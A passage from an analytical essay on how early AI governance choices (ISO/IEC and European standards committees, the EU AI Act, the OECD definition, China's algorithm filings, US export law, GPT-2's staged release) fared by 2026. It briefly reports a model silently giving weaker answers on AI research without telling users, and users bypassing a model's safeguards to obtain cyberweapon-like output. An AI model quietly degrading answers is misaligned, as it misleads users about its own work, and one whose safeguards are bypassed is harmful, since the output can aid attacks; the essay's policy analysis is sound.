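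But of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. The IEEE groups also had very few volunteers from these organisations. Cihon wanted the laboratories to learn how standards bodies work and send researchers to them. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies founded, become an official liaison to SC 42, which would let it comment on drafts and propose new standards. Alternatively, laboratories could develop a practice themselves and later hand it to a standards body. Bell Laboratories' C programming language and Adobe's PDF format both became ISO standards this way.

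He gave two examples of possible standards. The first was a safety procedure in which researchers would fill in a checklist before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check its behaviour. A later version might require outside certification and real-time monitoring of anyone using large amounts of computing hardware. The second was a common way to measure what AI systems can do, which governments could use in future agreements.

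Cihon also hoped that standards would change research culture, because people who repeat a safety procedure often enough come to treat it as routine. For instance, a software package might require researchers to answer questions about safety risks before training a model.

Cihon said that standards would be hardest to establish for fundamental research, where markets give companies little reason to adopt them. The further an activity is from a sale, the fewer customers can demand a standard. A hospital can ask for a certificate with the diagnostic system it buys, but it has no contract covering the experiments a laboratory ran three years earlier. World Trade Organization rules don't cover such research either. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by AI researchers. This is a serious limit, because developers would first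 encounter a dangerous new capability during research.

### What the committees published

In January 2019 SC 42 was drafting only two standards on AI itself, one on vocabulary and one describing systems that use machine learning. It was also preparing technical reports on bias, trustworthiness and the robustness of neural networks. Both standards came out in 2022. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal for standards. Forty-five countries were participating members by 2025.

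Cihon expected the earlier IEEE projects in the series to take about another year, but the fourth, on algorithmic bias, became a published standard only in 2024. The IEEE has since begun a project that was not on its 2019 list, on criteria for evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

SC 42's most prominent standard so far is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. An auditor can certify that an organisation has such a system. In 2025 the committee added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the auditors.

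Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, so at least one frontier developer has adopted a standard from the committee Cihon recommended. They also found that few organisations had adopted international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception. Their evidence comes from interviews because nobody publishes data on who uses which standard.

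Certifying a management system is also different from evaluating a model. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks and assigns someone to deal with them without testing whether its latest model could help someone build a weapon. Other SC 42 texts suit older technology. A 2024 specification on unwanted bias covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers, whereas a language model produces open-ended text. In July 2026 the committee was still drafting its guidance on the risks of generative AI, a common format for reporting AI incidents, and a series on testing. None of the major titles that Portail Qualité lists is specifically about frontier models.

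### The European standards

Europe gave standards a much stronger role. In June 2021, CEN-CENELEC, the partnership of two European standards bodies, set up a committee called JTC 21, partly on recommendations it had made in response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. That early discussion led directly to a committee that is still active.

JTC 21 writes standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard, the committee writes it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove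 that it broke the law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that companies can comply in another way, but they lose this advantage.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that work on the standards ran far behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards for high-risk AI systems to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

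On 19 October 2026, the European Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, and the rest were still in development.

EN 18286 is also evidence against the idea that early international standards would carry over into later law. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered similar topics, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. But European bodies can still adopt international standards in full, and Roberts and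 Ziosi report that they will do so for some of the SC 42 texts.

None of this yet covers the most capable models. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the category in the Act that includes large language models. MLex reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test a voluntary code of practice first. Independent experts wrote the code for these models, and the Commission offers it as a way to show compliance, though it does not give companies a presumption of conformity. Even so, when European officials needed detailed rules for frontier AI, they began with a document from a new process rather than one from the standards committees.

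### What standards bodies can do for advanced AI

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on rival documents. They focused on how to make large language models fair and asked whether the traditional standards bodies could deal with that problem.

Part of the difficulty was that standards committees settle disputes on technical grounds, but fairness is also a moral and legal question. US regulators, for example, use a rule of thumb that a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom.

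Participation was uneven too. Several large technology companies had placed experts on many national committees, which gave them influence over many votes in SC 42. OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, six years after Cihon's complaint. They had no tradition of taking part and saw little benefit in it. Civil society groups and poorer countries often lacked the time and money. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Efforts to bring in more people had also slowed the work because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

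Roberts and Ziosi concluded that standards bodies should work on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, and avoid the "leading edge" of AI, where methods are still changing. In their view, standards bodies should write general procedures, such as those for organising a company's risk management, and faster organisations should supply the detail. For example, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, might provide the benchmark.

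Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the traditional standards bodies altogether. Something similar happened with the internet, when ISO tried to write the standards and lost out to a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to function, while AI companies have much less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. The older bodies also already have governments' trust and a certification system. Roberts and Ziosi doubted that ISO's existing fast-track procedures would help much, since these are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny.

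The example of fairness may make the prospects for standards look worse than they are, because fairness is more contested than subjects such as what an incident report should contain. Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. But slow standard-setting is a problem for every subject. Cihon had partly anticipated Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour, since he thought early trials of safety procedures might go better outside SC 42, which could adopt the results later.

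*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes AI safety institutes as a source of this outside work. These government bodies study and test advanced AI, so they have technical knowledge that standards officials often lack. The paper compares three groups of countries that might write frontier standards with the institutes' help. The first is the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in 2024.

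| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

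These ratings are the paper's judgements rather than measurements, but the trade-off they describe is plausible. A small group of allies can move quickly, but China may reject what it produces. The paper therefore suggests using several groups at once, and the allies could later submit their work to SC 42. Most institutes would have needed a wider mandate and more staff to do this. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and the standards bodies still appeared weak. The Partnership on AI, however, had become a liaison to the ISO/IEC committees, as Cihon had recommended.

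### Lasting committees, less useful texts

Cihon's argument is strongest on persistence. SC 42 has grown steadily, and no rival has displaced it. There is less evidence that its standards will last, because the first two AI standards are only four years old. The vocabulary standard looks promising, since SC 42 is adding terms for advanced AI to it instead of writing a new one. Definitions may well outlast everything else the committee wrote in this period, because other standards rely on them.

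Relevance is much weaker, because so far the committees have mainly produced general management procedures and documents for narrower systems. Conversion could make these more useful. An auditor who already visits a frontier developer to check its management system could later also check its safety tests, and a common format for incident reports would be valuable whatever the technology. But someone would still have to write the tests, and by late 2026 most of that work was happening outside the committees.

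Contingency is harder to judge. SC 42 already existed when Cihon wrote, and the largest governments already supported international AI standards, so the committee would probably have grown without encouragement from people worried about advanced AI. But who joined it and what they proposed could have been different. If several leading laboratories had joined in 2019 with a draft safety procedure for research, auditors might now have an international standard to apply to frontier developers. Few laboratories joined, so Cihon's proposal never had a proper trial. Their absence does support his warning, because companies did not volunteer for standards that no customer was asking for.

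People in 2019 would also have struggled to predict whether standards would help. Cihon recognised that common standards make AI cheaper to deploy, which attracts investment and could speed up a race between developers. He expected safety standards and greater trust to offset this. As Europe's experience shows, lawmakers who rely on standards may also have to delay their rules when the standards are late, a risk Cihon did not discuss. The presumption of conformity makes the law easier to apply if the standard is demanding, but it protects careless companies if the standard is weak.

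Outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are getting. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The complaint led to a request for more openness in how the standards are developed, which the Ombudsman announced on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

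## Laws, legal definitions and regulators

A law binds companies whether or not their customers care, so early choices should last longer in law than in voluntary standards. But AI changed a great deal between 2018 and 2026, and lawmakers in Brussels, Beijing and Washington all faced systems that their first rules did not fit. How much of those rules they kept is some of the best evidence on whether early choices last.

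### The European Union's AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Companies did not have to follow them. The experts discussed longer-term concerns, such as artificial general intelligence, only briefly and noted that many people considered them unrealistic.

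In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed making some of this compulsory for high-risk uses of AI, with rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight. The bill it published in April 2021 set out legal duties in each of these areas. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to check its training data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person could overrule the software. The bill left social and environmental well-being to voluntary codes.

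Most of the 2019 list became law. The case that this outcome depended on the particular committee is weaker, because many other ethics codes of the time contained much the same principles, and a different committee would probably have written a similar list.

The bill took its structure from older EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against a set of essential requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, and then attaches the CE mark. National authorities can order unsafe products off the market. This approach works for an AI system with a fixed job, because the company can test it for that job, but it works badly for a large language model, because the developer can't know every use in advance. The same model may write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another.

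The 2021 bill for the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents the member governments, first dealt with general-purpose AI in a draft of November 2021, mainly to leave it outside the law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about extreme risks from AI, pressed for the law to cover it. By December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council had agreed that some duties should apply to general-purpose AI, and Parliament asked for further duties in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for these models that December, and the EU published the finished Act in July 2024.

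The European Parliament describes the EU's AI Act as regulating AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most other systems.

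This chapter's content counts against the claim that early choices carry over. Nothing in the guidelines, the White Paper or the 2021 bill pointed to a threshold of computing power. Lawmakers sorted models by capability because the method they had inherited, sorting by purpose, didn't work for these models. A new supervisor was also needed.

The existence of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is evidence that early choices matter. When ChatGPT made language models a political subject, EU officials had already been negotiating the bill for eighteen months. They agreed on the new chapter about a year later. The Act as a whole took more than three years from proposal to publication. A separate law for general-purpose models, begun in 2023 and moving at the same speed, would have been in its final negotiations in 2026, when the EU was loosening its AI rules, and might well have failed.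 The early bill therefore seems to have affected whether Europe has binding rules for frontier AI, although it contributed little to what those rules require.

The chapter also took a rule from product-safety law that may prove harmful. Its duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market. That timing makes sense for a toy, which hurts nobody before it is sold. But a developer may use a very capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the rules largely don't cover models kept inside the company. The imagined incident-reporting law of 2019 failed on relevance for the same reason.

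In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Parliament's own timeline lists the adoption in May, which matches neither date. Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the amendments reduced the burden on smaller organisations and banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

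Parliament said that the changes kept the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained about this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The delays have reversed the order in which the two parts of the law take effect. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The high-risk rules, which grew out of the 2019 guidelines, will not apply until December 2027. They remain in the law, but no company has had to obey them yet, and the EU could postpone them again.

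### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system was a smaller choice, but it has spread much further. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the definition in May 2019 as part of its AI principles. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, and so influences real or virtual environments.

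The US Congress copied the OECD's definition of AI almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The European Commission borrowed part of it for its 2021 bill, but added an annex listing the programming techniques that counted as AI. Critics objected that the list covered ordinary statistics, and somebody would have had to keep updating it. EU lawmakers eventually dropped the annex and moved closer to the OECD's definition.

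In November 2023 the OECD revised its own definition of an AI system. It added "content" to the list of outputs, to cover systems that write or draw. It also removed the requirement that people define the objectives, so that a system can count as AI even if its goals are only implicit in its training. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Act's definition closely follows the OECD's revised version, as do the definitions in the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and California's 2025 law on frontier models.

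Arthur described this kind of persistence. Companies that sell in several countries prefer a single definition, and governments gain little from inventing their own. But the definition also had to be revised to stay useful. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that a system that worked out its own goals was not AI. The OECD's revision closed that gap for laws written afterwards, but not for the American statute, which had copied the older text.

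However, the definition probably has little effect on how people govern advanced AI. It covers both spam filters and frontier models, so any law that treats the two differently needs a further test, such as the EU's computing threshold. If the Commission's annex had survived, the main difference would have been which simple programs the law covered, and language models would still have counted as AI.

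### China's algorithm filing system

China's government reused an early procedure more directly than any other government. In November 2018 the country's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its police ministry issued a rule requiring companies to assess the safety of their online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The rule was about controlling online speech, not AI.

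Regulators used the same phrase in their rules for recommendation algorithms, which came into force in March 2022. These algorithms choose which videos a person sees next or which courier gets an order. A company whose service met the description had ten working days after launch to file details with the regulator, including the algorithm's type and field of use and a self-assessment report. The rules also listed algorithms that generate or synthesise content, so the filing form already covered them.

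In January 2023, new rules for "deep synthesis", mainly deepfakes, required companies to use the same filing system. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a safety assessment and an algorithm filing in that system from any generative service with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities. Officials had written this test for social media and applied it to chatbots less than five years later.

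Regulators then added a second, much stricter requirement. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must complete a separate registration, which involves testing the model's answers. A technical document of February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90 per cent on a sample. The regulator announced that 302 services had completed this registration by the end of 2024. The older filing continues, but the registration is now the step that can keep a product off the market.

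The reuse is clear, but its relevance to advanced AI is more doubtful. The interim measures don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. The tests deal largely with forbidden political content, discrimination and similar problems of speech. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might pass without anyone asking about that ability. But the regulator already has files on every major developer and a routine for demanding test results. It could add questions about dangerous capabilities without building anything new, which would be a clear case of conversion.

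Government departments issued all of these rules. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China still has no dedicated national law on AI, but on 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a "basic" and comprehensive one. The agency had already made the same promise in July 2026, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. A 2017 government plan expected a first set of AI laws by 2025, and the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative programme in both 2023 and 2024. The legislature has so far taken the smaller step of adding an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

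A comprehensive law would outrank the departmental measures. It could allow heavier penalties and cover models that never reach the public. Legislators might replace the filing system, but they would more likely write it into the statute, because every change since 2018 has kept the previous procedure and built on it.

### American orders and statutes

In the United States, presidents' AI rules have been short-lived. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes, so the requirement lasted less than fifteen months. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model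 learns in training) under export control, but in May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

An executive order can remain in force after the presidency changes party. Biden left Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI in place. An organisation can also last longer than the policy that created it. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It still tests frontier models before release, and the James Madison Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models voluntarily since 2024.

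Statutes have lasted better, because repealing them takes both houses of Congress and usually the president. The National AI Initiative Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 survived both changes of administration. The 2018 Act's predecessor, a Cold War law from 1979, lapsed in 2001. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the 2018 Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

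For several years, Section 1758, the part of that Act most relevant to AI, seemed unlikely to matter. It told the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. The Commerce Department asked the public for suggestions and, in January 2020, controlled one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to analyse satellite images. But it did not draw up general lists of these technologies, and a congressional commission criticised it for this, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. For AI, the government used export law almost entirely to restrict chips.

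### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It provided for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, and it invoked no statute. Just Security observed that a president could not lawfully create a licensing system without an existing legal power or a new law from Congress.

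Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a power it already had to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week and offered a more powerful version, Mythos 5, to a limited group. The department's letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

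The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic told the AP, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

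On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, had evaluated the remaining risks. The models had been unavailable to the public for 18 days.

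The power came from the 2018 Act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was section 1758, the long-neglected part on emerging technologies, which allows "interim controls". The statute gives the example of informing a person that they need a licence. The other was a regulation under the Act that concerns foreign military intelligence.

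Neither ground fitted well. The regulation is aimed at particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export control office treated remote use of software as outside its jurisdiction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, partly on this ground.

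### Was the 2018 Act written with AI in mind?

AI was to some extent a concern behind the 2018 US export control reform bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Royce Introduces Bipartisan Export Control Reform Bill* (2018), which announced the bill in February, referred to China and "critical emerging technologies" without naming AI. A month later, according to Skadden's *House Committee Holds Hearing on Export Control Reform Bill* (2018), committee members worried about China and Russia acquiring American robotics and artificial intelligence. The relevant section of the finished law names no technology, but it asks an advisory committee to look for technologies likely to develop within five or ten years, a period that includes 2026.

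Officials read the Act the same way. In November 2018, three months after it became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed fourteen fields that might need controls. AI and machine learning were second on the list, with eleven examples that included natural language processing and "AI cloud technologies".

People in 2018 expected that the government might one day restrict AI exports under this Act. They were thinking of American know-how leaking to a rival, and don't seem to have considered that the government might use the Act to take a product away from the public, including Americans, because its safeguards had failed. They also designed a slower procedure, in which several agencies were supposed to identify a technology together, after inviting public comment, before Commerce controlled it. On 18 June, four members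 of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed this procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control office, testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for a letter of this kind (S&P Global, 2026).

A simpler explanation of the episode is that a government in a hurry uses whatever law is at hand. Mayer Brown wrote that Commerce had turned to "the tools at its disposal". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized officials for using export law for something it was not designed to do. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the lack of a standard process for evaluating frontier models, which leaves the government with imprecise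 tools when a concern arises.

The details favour this explanation. Commerce acted within days, skipped the procedure that Congress had laid down for emerging technologies and relied partly on a regulation about foreign spies. Biden had done something similar in 2023, when he based a reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Congress was not planning for AI in 1950, yet the law still served his purpose. The usefulness of a 2018 law is therefore weak evidence that anyone in 2018 planned well, though it does show that broad statutes persist and that officials find new uses for them.

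The early choice to pass the 2018 Act still mattered, because the government's next-best option was worse. Between 2001 and 2018, presidents had kept the export rules in force mainly through a law on international economic emergencies. Harvard Law Review notes that this law forbids controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes an AI model's answers. The legal basis for Commerce's letter was doubtful even with the 2018 Act. Without the Act, Commerce could perhaps have sent the same letter, but Anthropic would have had a stronger case for ignoring it.

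The Act also seems to have changed what "voluntary" means in the June order. When asked why the next developer would come forward, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only. If that is right, the order has become the first stage of a licensing system even though it rules out licensing, and developers take part under the threat of action under a 2018 statute.

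It is hard to say whether this is good for safety, and someone lobbying over the bill in 2018 could hardly have predicted it. The broad wording that let the government act quickly against a possible cyberweapon would also let it punish a company it disliked, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Clear criteria would make such punishment harder, but the government has not published any. It reportedly completed the framework in August, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

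## Publication norms, research culture and trained people

Baum's version of the argument relied on researchers' habits rather than laws. Newcomers learn these habits from the people who train them. A student whose supervisor always publishes the code behind a paper will probably do the same, and may later criticise papers that come without code. Reviewers can make such an expectation almost a rule, because researchers need to publish. People also keep their habits when they change jobs, so a practice from one laboratory can reappear in a company founded after the practice began.

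This works best when a field grows slowly. If a field triples in five years, at least two-thirds of its members are newcomers, who may learn mostly from one another. An employer can also forbid what the profession expects, such as publishing results.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In early 2019, AI researchers normally published their trained models along with their papers. On 14 February, OpenAI broke with this practice when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) describes how GPT-2 produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article from two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others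 and automate spam.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It wanted AI researchers to develop norms about publication, as biologists and computer security experts had been trying to do for years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

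OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI meanwhile shared the larger versions with four research organisations, which had to show it their papers 30 days before submitting them. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

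One of OpenAI's partners, a centre that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version scored 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk.

Supporters of the delay thought the danger was real. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied heavily on social media for the truth. Critics objected that independent researchers could not properly evaluate a model they did not have, and that useful applications had to wait. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives the example of a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts within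 24 hours, and could have done so earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once.

Critics also doubted that the delay could achieve much. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, although neither had a background in language modelling. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The engineer Chip Huyen thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

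The experiment could not show whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but this might mean that the delay had worked, that GPT-2 was too weak to be useful to criminals, or that skilled groups had hidden their activity. Solaiman and colleagues saw some people discuss misuse on public forums, and attributed the discussions to publicity around OpenAI's own announcement.

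There is better evidence about whether the norm spread. The developers of Grover, a similar model, also released it in steps, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its own models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. No law, contract or employer stopped him, so this is a clear case of peer influence. He also gave up little, because *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reported that his model performed significantly worse than the original. The Brown students published their replication, partly to show that it could be done.

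### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release didn't catch on. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry instead settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) presents staged release as one of several options and shows how easily it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before it published the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

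However, leading developers stopped publishing their best models. OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, only through its own servers. This could be a lasting effect of the GPT-2 decision, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because a company that gives away its models' weights has little left to sell.

The two explanations imply different behavior. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets will keep the weights of every valuable model private, dangerous or not, and sell access to as many people as it can, but one following the norm of 2019 will withhold a dangerous model even from paying customers and release it once the danger seems small.

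OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 fits the safety explanation, since it released the full model after nine months. Its decision to keep GPT-3's weights private fits the commercial explanation better. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta released an open alternative to GPT-3 in 2022. Withholding GPT-3's weights then did much less to limit access to the capability, but OpenAI still did not publish them. In 2023 OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had built GPT-4. Companies would probably have closed their models for commercial reasons even if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 model on the first day.

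In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for security reasons rather than commercial secrecy. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic's previous model had written two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

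If Anthropic had been interested only in secrecy, it would have sold the model to everyone through its own servers. Instead, it gave up those sales, at least for a time, and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. The limited release did bring publicity, and Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such releases as marketing. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but thought the caution was justified this time.

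The arrangement resembles the partnerships of 2019 more than the staged release. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately, and suggested vetting partners once and then giving them several models on the same terms. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a similar scheme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access that cover its current and later models.

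Some of the same people were involved in both decisions. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, and all three later helped found Anthropic. In June 2019, Clark described staged release to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. It is plausible that they drew on what they had learned from GPT-2.

But Anthropic might have reached the same decision without that experience. Security researchers have long reported flaws privately so that developers can fix them before attackers find out, and Anthropic could have borrowed the idea directly from them. OpenAI itself had cited computer security as an example to follow in 2019. Restricting models that can find such flaws may also have been an obvious step for any cautious company. OpenAI restricted its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Anthropic's announcement,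 and in Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, expected more restricted releases.

The older norm of openness also still had some influence. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the model gave weaker answers to some questions about AI research without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, researchers and developers objected strongly, and Anthropic soon changed the model so that it told users when it did this.

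Companies no longer always make these decisions alone. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. By the time the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the company had agreed to work with the government on future model releases, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. In other cases, the decision may still rest with the company. After OpenAI halted a model's release in September 2026, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a voluntary process (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

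### What happened to the NeurIPS impact statements

A conference can enforce a norm more directly than a company can, because it can reject papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the good and bad effects of their work on society. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

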